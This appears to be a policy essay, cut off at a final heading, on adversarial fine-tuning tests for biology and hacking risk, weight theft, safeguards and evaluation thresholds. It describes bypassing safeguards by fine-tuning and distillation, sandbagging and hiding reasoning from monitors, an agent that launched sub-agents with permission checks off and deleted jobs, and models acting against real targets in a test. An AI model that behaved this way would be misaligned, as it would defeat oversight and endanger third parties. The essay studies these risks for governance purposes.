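A successful test produces a model that is more dangerous than the one the developer built, and someone could steal it. Even the largest models fit on a portable drive. The download of Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes, according to Forkast. A thief might need only the changes made by fine-tuning. LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, usually changes the equivalent of 1% to 2% of the parameters and can store the changes in a separate file. For a model the size of K3, that file would be roughly 16 to 31 gigabytes, and anyone could combine it with the public weights.

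If the original weights are public, stealing a version of the model with its refusals removed would save an attacker a few hundred dollars. Stealing a version that had undergone capability training could save millions of dollars and months of expert work. The theft would be worse if the original weights were closed, because the thief would also get a model that was otherwise unavailable. The training data need protection too, since an attacker could use them on another model.

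Developers could confine the work to a secure facility with vetted staff and computers that have no outside connection. But realistic testing should include web browsing, which those computers would not allow. A stored collection of web pages would be safer than live browsing but would leave out material that an attacker could find.

Deleting the fine-tuned model after the test limits how long a thief has to steal it. Every saved version must be deleted, including those from failed runs, and an outsider can't confirm that no copy remains. Deletion also makes a disputed result harder to check. The authority could store the training recipe and data securely and repeat the training if necessary, but it would then pay for the training twice.

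Publishing a detailed account of a successful test creates another risk, because attackers could follow it. OpenAI kept the modified weights private and only outlined its methods, and Wallace and colleagues judged that the benefits of openness outweighed the remaining risk. But with only an outline, readers can't tell whether a better training recipe would have been easy to find. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the budget, the general types of training and the plot of scores against spending, and to show the full recipe only to cleared reviewers. Reviewers need the recipe most when the score is low, because a weak recipe could be the cause.

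### Who can afford it?

The largest developers can easily pay. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, so a $5 million test would have added about 0.1%. Its costs have grown since. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that sum for the first half of 2026 alone, though it includes more than training.

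For smaller developers, the same test could take a large share of the training budget. Tse and colleagues would allow simplified evaluation for models well below the frontier. This would be sensible if testers first removed the model's refusals, which costs little, and went on to capability training only if the score then came near the limit. Testing only the released version would be riskier, because the safety gap widens as models grow.

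Outside evaluators face different obstacles. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so loading Kimi K3 would take about 20 of them, and retraining it fully would take several times as many. Renting 20 chips costs about $29,000 a month, which many organisations could afford. They would find it harder to match OpenAI's in-house training methods, and they can't fine-tune a closed-weight model at all unless the developer gives them access. Tse and colleagues say that audits of open-weight systems need full access to the weights and internal states. Before release, evaluators depend on the developer for that access too.

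Evaluators could direct the training on the developer's machines, but the developer would see their methods and control their working conditions. A shared public facility would give evaluators more independence. If every developer paid the full cost of its own test there, a company training a $30 million model would pay as much as one training a $500 million model. A fee of 1% of the training cost would raise $300,000 from the first and $5 million from the second, so fees from the larger models would have to subsidise tests of the smaller ones.

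## How well do the results predict later misuse?

Test scores predict fairly well what a model can do on a computer, but they are a poor guide to the harm that follows. In 2026, an open-weight model that did well on hacking tests also produced working attacks on a real web browser. In biology, models that outscored experts on written tests gave novices no clear advantage in finishing laboratory work. There is little evidence about attempted attacks or actual damage in either field.

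A score leads to harm only through a chain of events. The model has to do well on practical tasks as well as on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions or exercises. It has to be useful to an actual person, that person has to attempt an attack, and the attack has to work. The extra harm that a model causes in a year is then

extra harm = (N₁ × p₁ − N₀ × p₀) × D

Here N₀ is the number of attacks that people would attempt without the model, and p₀ is their chance of success. N₁ and p₁ are the same quantities once the model is available, and D is the average damage from a successful attack. Suppose ten groups a year attempt an attack and 1% succeed. If a model raises their chance to 2%, it causes one extra success every ten years. If it also encourages 20 more groups to try, it causes one extra success every two years. An adversarial fine-tuning test provides evidence about p₁ but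 not about N₁.

### From biology benchmarks to laboratory work

Many biology benchmarks are now too easy to show that a model is less capable than an expert. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). Some of this ability carries over to practical work. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which introduces tasks combining biology and programming, reports that an OpenAI model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to join pieces of DNA.

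Models also help people solve biology problems that can be done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. The 57 participants worked on eight sets of tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. Models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were not using the models' full abilities.

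The largest study of whether this help extends to physical work is a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked through tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half could use only the internet, while the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

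The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6%).

Nine successes are too few to conclude that the models were useless. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have more than doubled the success rate or cut it by about three quarters. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

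Their other results slightly favour the models. People with models succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%, just short of statistical significance), and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the team estimated that access to models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. That whole range falls just below the one Zhang and colleagues found for computer tasks, 2.63 to 6.87. The two studies measured different things, but the contrast suggests that much of the help models give on computer tasks did not carry over to laboratory work.

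### Bad hands or bad advice?

The group with models did worse at only one step, finishing the DNA assembly. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined chat logs and laboratory notebooks to find out why. Before the physical work, participants had to choose the right materials from a list, which they could do entirely at a computer.

The original analysis counted 56 people with access to models as having requested the right materials, and only 12 of them (21%) succeeded. This made lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle, but many of the 56 had requested several options and then used the wrong ones. Of the 29 people who used materials and a method that could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded.

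The models had often given wrong advice at this stage, but Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. Sixty participants using models had requested materials. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have finished the task. This estimate is optimistic, because people who chose the wrong materials might also have been worse at the physical work. Even so, a trial of 2025 models is weak evidence about later models.

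A smaller study of newer models was more reassuring. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Beam, an open-weight model that correctly answered 61% of questions on laboratory work with dangerous pathogens, compared with a reference score of 31% for human experts. Reflection then gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus. Half could use only Beam and half only Moonshot's Kimi K3. Nine of the ten Beam users and eight of the ten Kimi users scored zero.

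Reflection concludes that neither Beam nor Kimi K3 gives novices material help. However, one Kimi K3 user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total. A serious attack may need only one such person, so the best result could matter more than the average. The study also had no group without a model, so it can compare the two models but can't measure how much either one helps.

The larger gap in the evidence concerns people who already have some training. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with basic university biology may gain more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. METR wants researchers to start designing studies of expert teams, although these teams would be harder to recruit and their success harder to define. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that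 the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They base this on their team's roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not on a trial.

### How good were the forecasts?

Before the results of the Active Site trial were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the median predictions with the actual results in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts.

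| Group | Predicted success, internet only | Predicted success with models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters expected models to help far more than they did, and the virologists, who knew the most about the work, were the least accurate. On benchmarks, however, forecasters have usually underestimated how fast models would improve. A panel of experts is therefore not a reliable substitute for measuring how much a model helps.

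Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the forecasters saw the trial's results. The median was 0.7% for a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of model users and 5% of the others succeeded, and 1.3% if 50% of participants succeeded.

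These answers imply that every ten percentage points of novice success add about 0.2 percentage points to the risk of an outbreak. They also imply a risk of about 0.2% even if no novice succeeded, presumably because skilled people and laboratory accidents can cause outbreaks too. A fivefold rise in novice success would then only about double the risk. The estimates are guesses about an event that may never happen, so nobody can check them as Parry and colleagues checked the predictions about the trial.

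### From hacking scores to working attacks

Hacking tests are closer to real misuse because the target is software in both cases. The clearest example is GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete exploits, which are programs that use a software flaw to break in. About five months earlier, their employer, Anthropic, had announced the first model able to do this. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

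Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but researchers at Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion about GLM-5.3's skill. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested the model on the Firefox browser. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox's security fixes before the updated browser reaches users. GLM-5.3 used that code to build attacks that would let a web page steal files from a visitor's computer. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), it succeeded against all six versions current between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each. It had only a few simple tools and no help after the opening instruction.

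Benchmark results are therefore much more strongly linked to performance on practical tasks in hacking than in biology. In an approval decision, the Firefox result would count against GLM-5.3 even if fine-tuning did not make the model more capable.

It is less clear how much damage has followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his claim, made in his newsletter a few weeks earlier, that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the Anthropic model that caused so much alarm in April had leaked. He had argued that GLM-5.3 was just as capable, and that little had visibly changed in the month or more since its release.

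Then, in what some people called Black October, a series of critical flaws emerged in widely used software, including the programming language PHP and the code-hosting service GitLab. Thieves then stole billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. On 30 October, Lambert still largely stood by his argument but said he was nervous about it and no longer sure "fine" was the right word. He now expects a costly and turbulent change in how companies maintain software, though not a collapse.

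The October incidents do not settle whether the test results predict later misuse. Finding a flaw is not yet an attack, and Lambert notes that developers are already building fixes. He also considers hacks in the cryptocurrency industry a poor indicator of new harm to society, because the industry has a long history of them. None of this evidence links the incidents to a modified open-weight model.

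A lack of reported misuse offers only limited reassurance. A criminal who runs a downloaded model leaves no record with its developer, and victims may never learn which tools the attacker used. Two or three months is also a short time to judge a release that nobody can reverse. However, defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge.

### Evidence of attempts

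Developers of closed-weight models can see some attempts at misuse. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) summarises five cases that Anthropic made public in September. In each, scientists turned to the company's Claude chatbot for work that might have helped someone make a biological weapon. Such research can have a legitimate purpose, so the cases do not establish that the scientists were trying to build a weapon, but they suggest that the people worth worrying about may be trained scientists, whom the Active Site trial excluded.

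Terrorism cases provide more direct evidence. By July 2026, counter-terrorism researchers had recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which someone used AI as an operational assistant. The cases involved at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths. People who attempt attacks evidently do turn to AI, but the count doesn't show how many of the attacks would have failed without it. In the formula above, the count is evidence about N₁ but provides almost none about the difference between p₁ and p₀.

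### Why a test can understate the danger

A released model can become more useful without any change to its weights. METR notes that outside developers may need months to build the tools and techniques that bring out a model's full value, and that many of the trial's participants were slow to learn to use the models well. For example, 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to examine. For such reasons, Hong and colleagues warn that their result may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", a phrase from OpenAI's paper on gpt-oss.

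Attackers can also combine models. Suppose an attack has two steps with independent chances of success. Model A gives a 90% chance at the first step and 20% at the second, while model B gives 30% and 80%. An attacker would succeed 18% of the time using only A, 24% using only B, and 72% using A for the first step and B for the second. Testers who examined each model separately would miss this. OpenAI declined to test gpt-oss in combination with other models.

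Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that open models gained hazardous chemistry skills when fine-tuned on harmless-looking answers from safeguarded models. An open-weight model's worst-case capability can therefore rise when another company releases a better closed-weight model. A test result reflects both the model and whatever else was available at the time.

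Trials with people can't easily keep up with these changes. METR reports that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, during which companies launched four new frontier models. METR proposes holding such trials about every six months to check whether testers are still interpreting the faster benchmarks correctly, but only for releases that a developer can at least partly reverse. If a trial finds a problem six months after a company has published a model's weights, the company can do little about it.

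### Why a test can overstate the danger

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a seven-figure budget, but most people who misuse AI have neither. Studies by Active Site and Reflection both found that giving novices access to a model that outscores experts does not turn them into experts. Novices may not recognise a wrong answer, and they often don't know what to ask next.

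Harm also depends on steps that no language model performs. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and divided the work into separate tasks so that participants never had to carry out the whole process. A real attacker would have to obtain equipment and materials without attracting attention, do the physical work and then find a way to cause harm with the product. Each of these steps can fail no matter how good the model's advice is.

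Hacking has fewer physical obstacles but still takes several steps. Lambert points out that someone with the Firefox exploit would have to set up a malicious website, get Firefox users to visit it before they installed the update, and find a profitable use for the stolen files. KIberblick reports that Firefox 159 fixed the vulnerability. An exploit that works in a test may therefore be useful to attackers for only days or weeks.

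Other studies of human users suggest that the size of the effect depends heavily on what researchers measure. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies including a controlled trial in which Claude Opus 4 raised scores 2.53-fold and an Anthropic laboratory trial with eight people that found no evidence of help. An authority that converted the 2.53-fold increase directly into a risk of attack would probably overestimate the danger.

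### One group can modify a model for everyone

Most misusers lack the skill to fine-tune a model, but that is less reassuring when the weights are public. Once one group has fine-tuned the model, anyone else can download the result or pay a company to run it. Versions with their refusals removed already circulate on the same public sites as the originals.

In July 2026, testers put terrorism-related requests to 27 models, including two of these stripped versions, which complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. The testers asked each question once and did not rephrase it after a refusal, so a user needed no particular skill to get these models to comply. But the 27 models together fully refused only 57% of the time, so stripping a model increases compliance less than it would if ordinary versions always refused.

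A model with a high rate of compliance can also give little useful help, because removing refusals can damage the model and a compliant answer can be wrong. But the result still counters the objection that few criminals could carry out the fine-tuning themselves.

Someone who downloads a model whose safeguards have been removed gets its answers but not the laboratory skill of the people who modified it, so the objection that biological attacks require physical work still applies. In hacking, a skilled group can pass on far more of the attack, because it can publish working exploits along with the model. The same worst-case score is therefore likely to mean more widespread danger in hacking than in biology.

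### What happened to the forecast for gpt-oss?

When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it predicted that the model would stay below the company's High threshold even after fine-tuning, and that publishing the weights would add little to the danger from existing open-weight models. The trials and incident reports described above contain only indirect evidence on these predictions, because none of them compares either one with what people later did with gpt-oss.

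The Active Site laboratory trial gives the first prediction some support. OpenAI defines High capability in biology by how much a model helps novices, and its fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about as well as o3. In the trial, participants who could use o3 and several other leading models did not complete significantly more of the work than those who could not. But a trial this small could have missed a moderate effect, and no participant used a version of gpt-oss fine-tuned for biology.

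The second prediction has become easier to defend over time. In November 2026, Reflection compared the released gpt-oss with 12 other open-weight models. All 13 beat the expert reference score on the pathogen questions. Gpt-oss also refused 61% of high-risk biology requests, while ten of the others refused 36% or less, so an attacker now has little reason to start with gpt-oss. Open-weight models are also improving quickly at hacking. AISI found that the best open-weight model of June 2026 performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as a leading closed-weight model from February.

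The prediction that gpt-oss adds little to the danger becomes more reliable as rival models improve. But it becomes less certain that the model is still below the threshold, because better tools, cheaper computing and new training data let attackers do more with the same weights.

Researchers could check the threshold prediction more directly by running OpenAI's original tests on the hundreds of modified versions of gpt-oss that people have published and comparing the best scores with those OpenAI reached in 2025. If any version scored clearly higher, OpenAI's estimate of the worst case was too low or has since become too low. If none did, the result would be only mildly reassuring, because most public versions probably just remove refusals, and a capable attacker would have good reason to keep a more dangerous version private.

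## Does the test matter if the weights stay closed?

The test matters less when the weights stay closed, and a simpler version without capability training is often enough. Customers who can't download a model can't retrain it, so testing a helpful-only version usually shows about the most they could get from it. Capability training becomes important if someone steals the weights, an insider retrains the model, or the developer later publishes the weights. As of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI already treat some of their closed models as above a biology threshold, so a worst-case test of those models would only confirm what the companies assume, and approval would depend on safeguards and security.

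### The case for testing the deployed system

Customers of a closed-weight model can normally only send it requests, and the developer's classifiers (smaller models that look for dangerous content) can block a request or its answer. Testers who get a high score by changing the weights have therefore measured a model that no customer can use. On this view, an authority should test the system as customers use it, with every classifier switched on.

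Tse and colleagues accept part of this argument. They think risk thresholds can be higher for closed-weight models than for open-weight ones, because safeguards and restricted access reduce the risk if they work.

Anthropic relies on this reasoning for its strongest products. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is available to everyone. Mythos has looser safeguards, and organisations have to apply to use it.

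A developer can also repair a closed system after release. In mid-2026, a jailbreak prompted the US government to impose export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases.

Monitoring works best across many requests, because someone planning an attack can split the work into questions that each look harmless. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's 186-page document, explains that Anthropic wants to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days for this reason. The company says it caught several attackers using stolen accounts or access keys only because it compared many requests over time.

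Some evidence suggests that monitoring finds real misuse. Besides the biology cases that Anthropic made public in September, the company blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks and surveillance, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes hacking cases involving its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which are less capable than Mythos. But a developer can report only the misuse it noticed. Some companies also have better safeguards than others. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the cost of getting past safeguards varied more than a hundredfold across four leading closed models.

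Testing the deployed system makes good sense for a decision about release. It is less adequate as a condition for approving more capable models, because it covers only people who reach the model through the protected service.

### Stolen weights

A thief who copies the weights gets the model without its classifiers or monitoring, and can fine-tune it freely. The developer can't ban the thief or take the file back.

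Anthropic's current security standard is meant to stop criminal gangs, hacktivists and corporate spies. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the standard isn't meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that break in through a series of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer meets the higher standard of stopping those attackers too.

The company lists ten controls, including requiring two people to approve access to the weights and limiting how fast data can leave its systems. The rate limit works because the weights are so large. If a developer capped unexplained outgoing traffic at 1 gigabyte an hour, copying a file the size of Kimi K3 would take 65 days, which gives the security team time to notice.

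Anthropic expects theft of model weights to become harder to prevent. It keeps adding data centres, some with weaker security, and attackers are getting better tools. Stricter checks on customers also make theft more attractive, since they leave fewer other ways to use the model without safeguards.

None of this yields a probability, but even a small yearly risk adds up. If q is the chance that thieves take a developer's weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft in n developer-years is

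1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose q is 2%. Over five years, the chance of at least one theft is about 10% for one developer and about 64% for a group of ten. These figures assume that thefts are independent, which they may not be, because many developers rely on the same cloud companies and software.

The right test for weight theft is full capability training with a large budget, because a group able to steal the weights can probably afford to retrain the model. Evaluators also have to compare the result with what the thief could download legally. Stealing Mythos 5 would give a thief less of an advantage in hacking now that the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched it on AISI's cyber ranges. That match is little evidence of what a thief would gain in biology, or from Mythos 5's successors.

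### Fine-tuning services and copied answers

Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model without handing over its weights. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a private version on them, and the customer uses that version through the developer's service.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues undid the refusal training of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, using ten examples and less than $0.20. The experiment is old and is weak evidence about services that screen uploaded examples and filter the fine-tuned model's answers. But attackers can try to disguise their examples, so attempts are likely wherever a developer sells fine-tuning for a model with hazardous skills, and how often they succeed will depend on the screening.

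Testers should try to train new capabilities into the model through the developer's fine-tuning service, with the same data limits, training methods and screening that a customer would face. A multimillion-dollar test on the raw weights would overstate what customers can do, while testing a helpful-only model would miss any skills they could add with their own data. If the developer doesn't sell fine-tuning for its most capable model, customers can't add capabilities to that model this way.

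Customers can still copy part of a closed model's ability by fine-tuning a different model on its answers, which is known as distillation. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the copy gets better at coding, hacking or biology. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes the main defence, which replaces the model's visible reasoning with shorter summaries. The company tested its defences by fine-tuning other models on real transcripts. The summaries clearly reduced what these models learned about coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed.

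Kaunismaa and colleagues showed that a model can learn hazardous chemistry skills from another model's harmless-looking answers. To measure this danger, testers have to fine-tune a second model on the closed model's answers. Testing a helpful-only version of the closed model, or giving the closed model capability training, would not show how much the second model can learn.

### Insiders and internal use

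Employees and contractors often work with fewer safeguards than customers do. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms. Many of the firms that hired them could not have screened out someone seeking help with a known type of weapon.

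The setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the record of what they would have flagged. Anthropic later used another model to search the transcripts, and that model flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Even so, Anthropic wrote that the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

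Some contractors also obtained an access key they should not have had. For about two weeks, it let them use Mythos Preview, at the time one of the company's most capable models, without biology classifiers, though they did not get the weights.

Since all these people could only send requests to a model, a helpful-only version would be a suitable test of what they might have obtained. But an employee who can start training runs could use the developer's best methods and data, so capability training is the right test for that case. Such attacks are probably much rarer, because few people have the access and colleagues may notice a large training run. Still, insiders do leak weights. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a copy of an older model.

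Internal monitoring has gaps too. At Anthropic, an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of those deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic learned of this from the deletions, not from its monitoring. The company believes the agent made a mistake but has no record to confirm this.

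Models that developers never release are a problem for the case against testing. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one such model. The Next Web calls Model 2 somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and notes that it has not gone through the full set of pre-release tests. Model 2 scored 62.8% on Anthropic's measure of how well a model can substitute for its researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Because Model 2 has no public version, an authority that examined only deployed systems would miss the most capable model the company was known to have at the time, which may be the best guide to what a larger training run would produce.

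### Later publication

Developers sometimes release the weights of a model after selling access to it. In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI did this with its best model of 2024. A developer is unlikely to release a flagship model's weights while the model still earns money, but this becomes more plausible once a newer model has replaced it.

Publishing a model's weights calls for a test with full capability training, because anyone could then modify the model. The best time for that test is just before publication, since a test done at the approval stage might be a year or two out of date by then. If the developer needs separate permission to publish, the authority can ignore possible publication when it decides on the next training run. Otherwise, it would have to treat every closed model as one that might become open.

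### Sandbagging

A model can underperform on purpose even if its weights stay closed, so the authority could approve a larger training run based on a false score.

There is little evidence so far that models sandbag without being deliberately trained to. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use found no sandbagging. It also reports that the model is among the most capable Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which makes the absence of visible sandbagging a little less reassuring.

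A short round of fine-tuning on correct answers to the hazardous task would usually solve the problem here, if the testers have correct answers. A helpful-only model is not enough, since Taylor and colleagues found in their experiments that a model can stop refusing and still answer badly on purpose. Full capability training is more than the problem requires.

### The helpful-only model as a ceiling

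Developers often treat the helpful-only version of a closed model as the most dangerous form they need to test. They reason that a jailbreak can at best make a model answer as fully as it can, which the helpful-only version already does. OpenAI used a helpful-only version of o3 in its biology comparison, and Anthropic used one of Mythos 5.1 for much of its biology testing.

Let P be the highest score that an outsider can reach through the developer's service, and H the score of the helpful-only version. The usual assumption about closed systems is that P ≤ H. For someone who has the weights, the relationship that matters is

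H ≤ C*(M,B)

This holds for true scores whenever the attacker's budget, B, covers the cost of producing the helpful-only version. Suppose the limit is 55, H is 52 and C* is 58. The model passes if the weights stay closed and fails if they leak. A helpful-only test shows only that it passes with closed weights.

The test of gpt-oss suggests that the gap between H and C* can be small, because training in the hazardous skills seemed to add little beyond the effect of removing refusals and adding a browser. If that holds for larger models, a helpful-only version with good tools captures most of the danger for far less money. But this evidence comes from one model and a limited training effort.

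The gap is probably largest for a model whose developer filtered hazardous text out of its training data. A helpful-only version would score low because it never learned the material, but someone who stole the weights might restore the missing skill cheaply, as Maiwald and colleagues did with protein models.

Even P ≤ H can fail, because testers may not have a good helpful-only version. Anthropic took several of its biology scores for Mythos 5.1 from an earlier version of the model, since the final one tended to refuse. (Elsewhere in the same document, Anthropic says it used the final version for all these evaluations.) The earlier version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the hazardous tasks. Reviewers also caught Mythos 5.1 guessing at figures and making large scaling errors, and Anthropic says such problems may be worse in the helpful-only version. The company doesn't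 think this changes its conclusions.

Attackers may also have better prompts and tools than the testers. An outsider who connects the model to specialist software could get more from it than the developer's staff did.

Removing safeguards for a test creates new risks. In July 2026, AISI ran one hacking exercise 122 times on several models that had internet access and no safeguards. In ten of the runs, the models took a total of 19 actions against real targets, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Testers who remove a closed model's safeguards therefore need to contain the model as well as guard it against theft.

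### Models already above a threshold

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a known type of weapon with potentially catastrophic effects. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new type.

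Anthropic finds it hard to say with full confidence whether Mythos 5.1 has crossed CB-1, but treats the model as if it has, as it did with earlier models. The test scores support that decision. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. On a virology test with images, it scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.221 for human experts.

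If a gate required the worst-case score to stay below CB-1, more fine-tuning could only confirm the failure, and it would cost several million dollars.

The same is true of OpenAI, which was treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in 2025, before it released gpt-oss. Counting such models across companies would be misleading because the thresholds differ. OpenAI's High level concerns help for novices, while CB-1 concerns help for people with some technical education.

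For hacking, the count would leave out some of the most capable models. Anthropic has no formal cyber threshold, although it says Mythos 5.1 has the strongest overall hacking ability of any model it has released. To include such models, an authority would have to set a threshold itself.

The authority could still learn something about CB-2 from a worst-case test. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 is below that level because the model has few original ideas, shows poor strategic judgement and makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. Biology experts rated its help at a median of 2 out of 4, and no expert has given any model the top score. Anthropic's list of biology evaluations for Mythos 5.1 includes expert trials and automated tests but no attempt to improve the model's biology skills by fine-tuning. It is not known whether such training could fix these weaknesses, and the answer could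 change a decision about CB-2.

The company's judgement about the next version also rests partly on human exercises. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees that Mythos 5.2 has not reached CB-2, but asks what result would have shown that it had. In one exercise, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submitted work without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Without a stated limit, these results can't settle whether the model has reached CB-2, and neither could a higher score after fine-tuning.

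Anthropic has also changed its threshold for new weapons, which used to cover models that could "significantly help" an attacker. The Next Web reports that the company thinks its models may do that, but that they don't meet the revised definition.

Once a developer assumes that a model is above a threshold, it has less reason to measure how far above it is. Anthropic says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the necessary protections are already in place. This is a sensible use of a company's staff, but an authority may want to distinguish a model just above CB-1 from one close to CB-2, because theft of the second would do more harm.

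### Fable and Mythos

Because Fable and Mythos have the same weights, they have the same worst-case capability. An authority could test the shared model in four forms, and each test would measure something different.

| Form of the model | Who could use it | What could change its score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable with its safeguards | Any customer | New filters |
| Mythos with looser safeguards | Approved organisations | New filters |
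| Helpful-only version | Anthropic's testers, or a thief who removes the refusals | Better prompts and tools |
| Version after capability training | A thief or insider with money and skill | Better training data and methods, or cheaper computing |

Fable's score can change quickly even if Anthropic leaves the weights alone. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). It had introduced the new classifier by the start of July. In August, it reduced the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocks by about 85% (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic wanted to stop blocking harmless work, but it kept the restrictions on riskier fields such as virology.

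These changes may all have been reasonable, but a test of the deployed system in June would have been out of date by August. A test of the weights would have stayed current longer, though it would not have shown whether an ordinary customer could get dangerous help.

If Anthropic applied to train a larger model, testing whether the existing one can be dangerous would be of little use to the authority. It would need to know whether the safeguards cover everyone with access to the model, including contractors, and whether the company can stop a determined thief from stealing the weights. The eleven months without biology classifiers are a poor record on safeguards, and Anthropic already says that its security is not designed to stop the most capable states.

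## Who runs such tests today, and does any rule require them?

OpenAI is the only developer known to have published scores from an adversarial fine-tuning test that included capability training. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, ran a narrower test on its Inkling model in 2026 and published only the conclusion. No law in the European Union, California or New York expressly requires such a test. The EU's code of practice comes closest to requiring one, because it lists fine-tuning as one way to bring out a model's full ability.

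### What developers report

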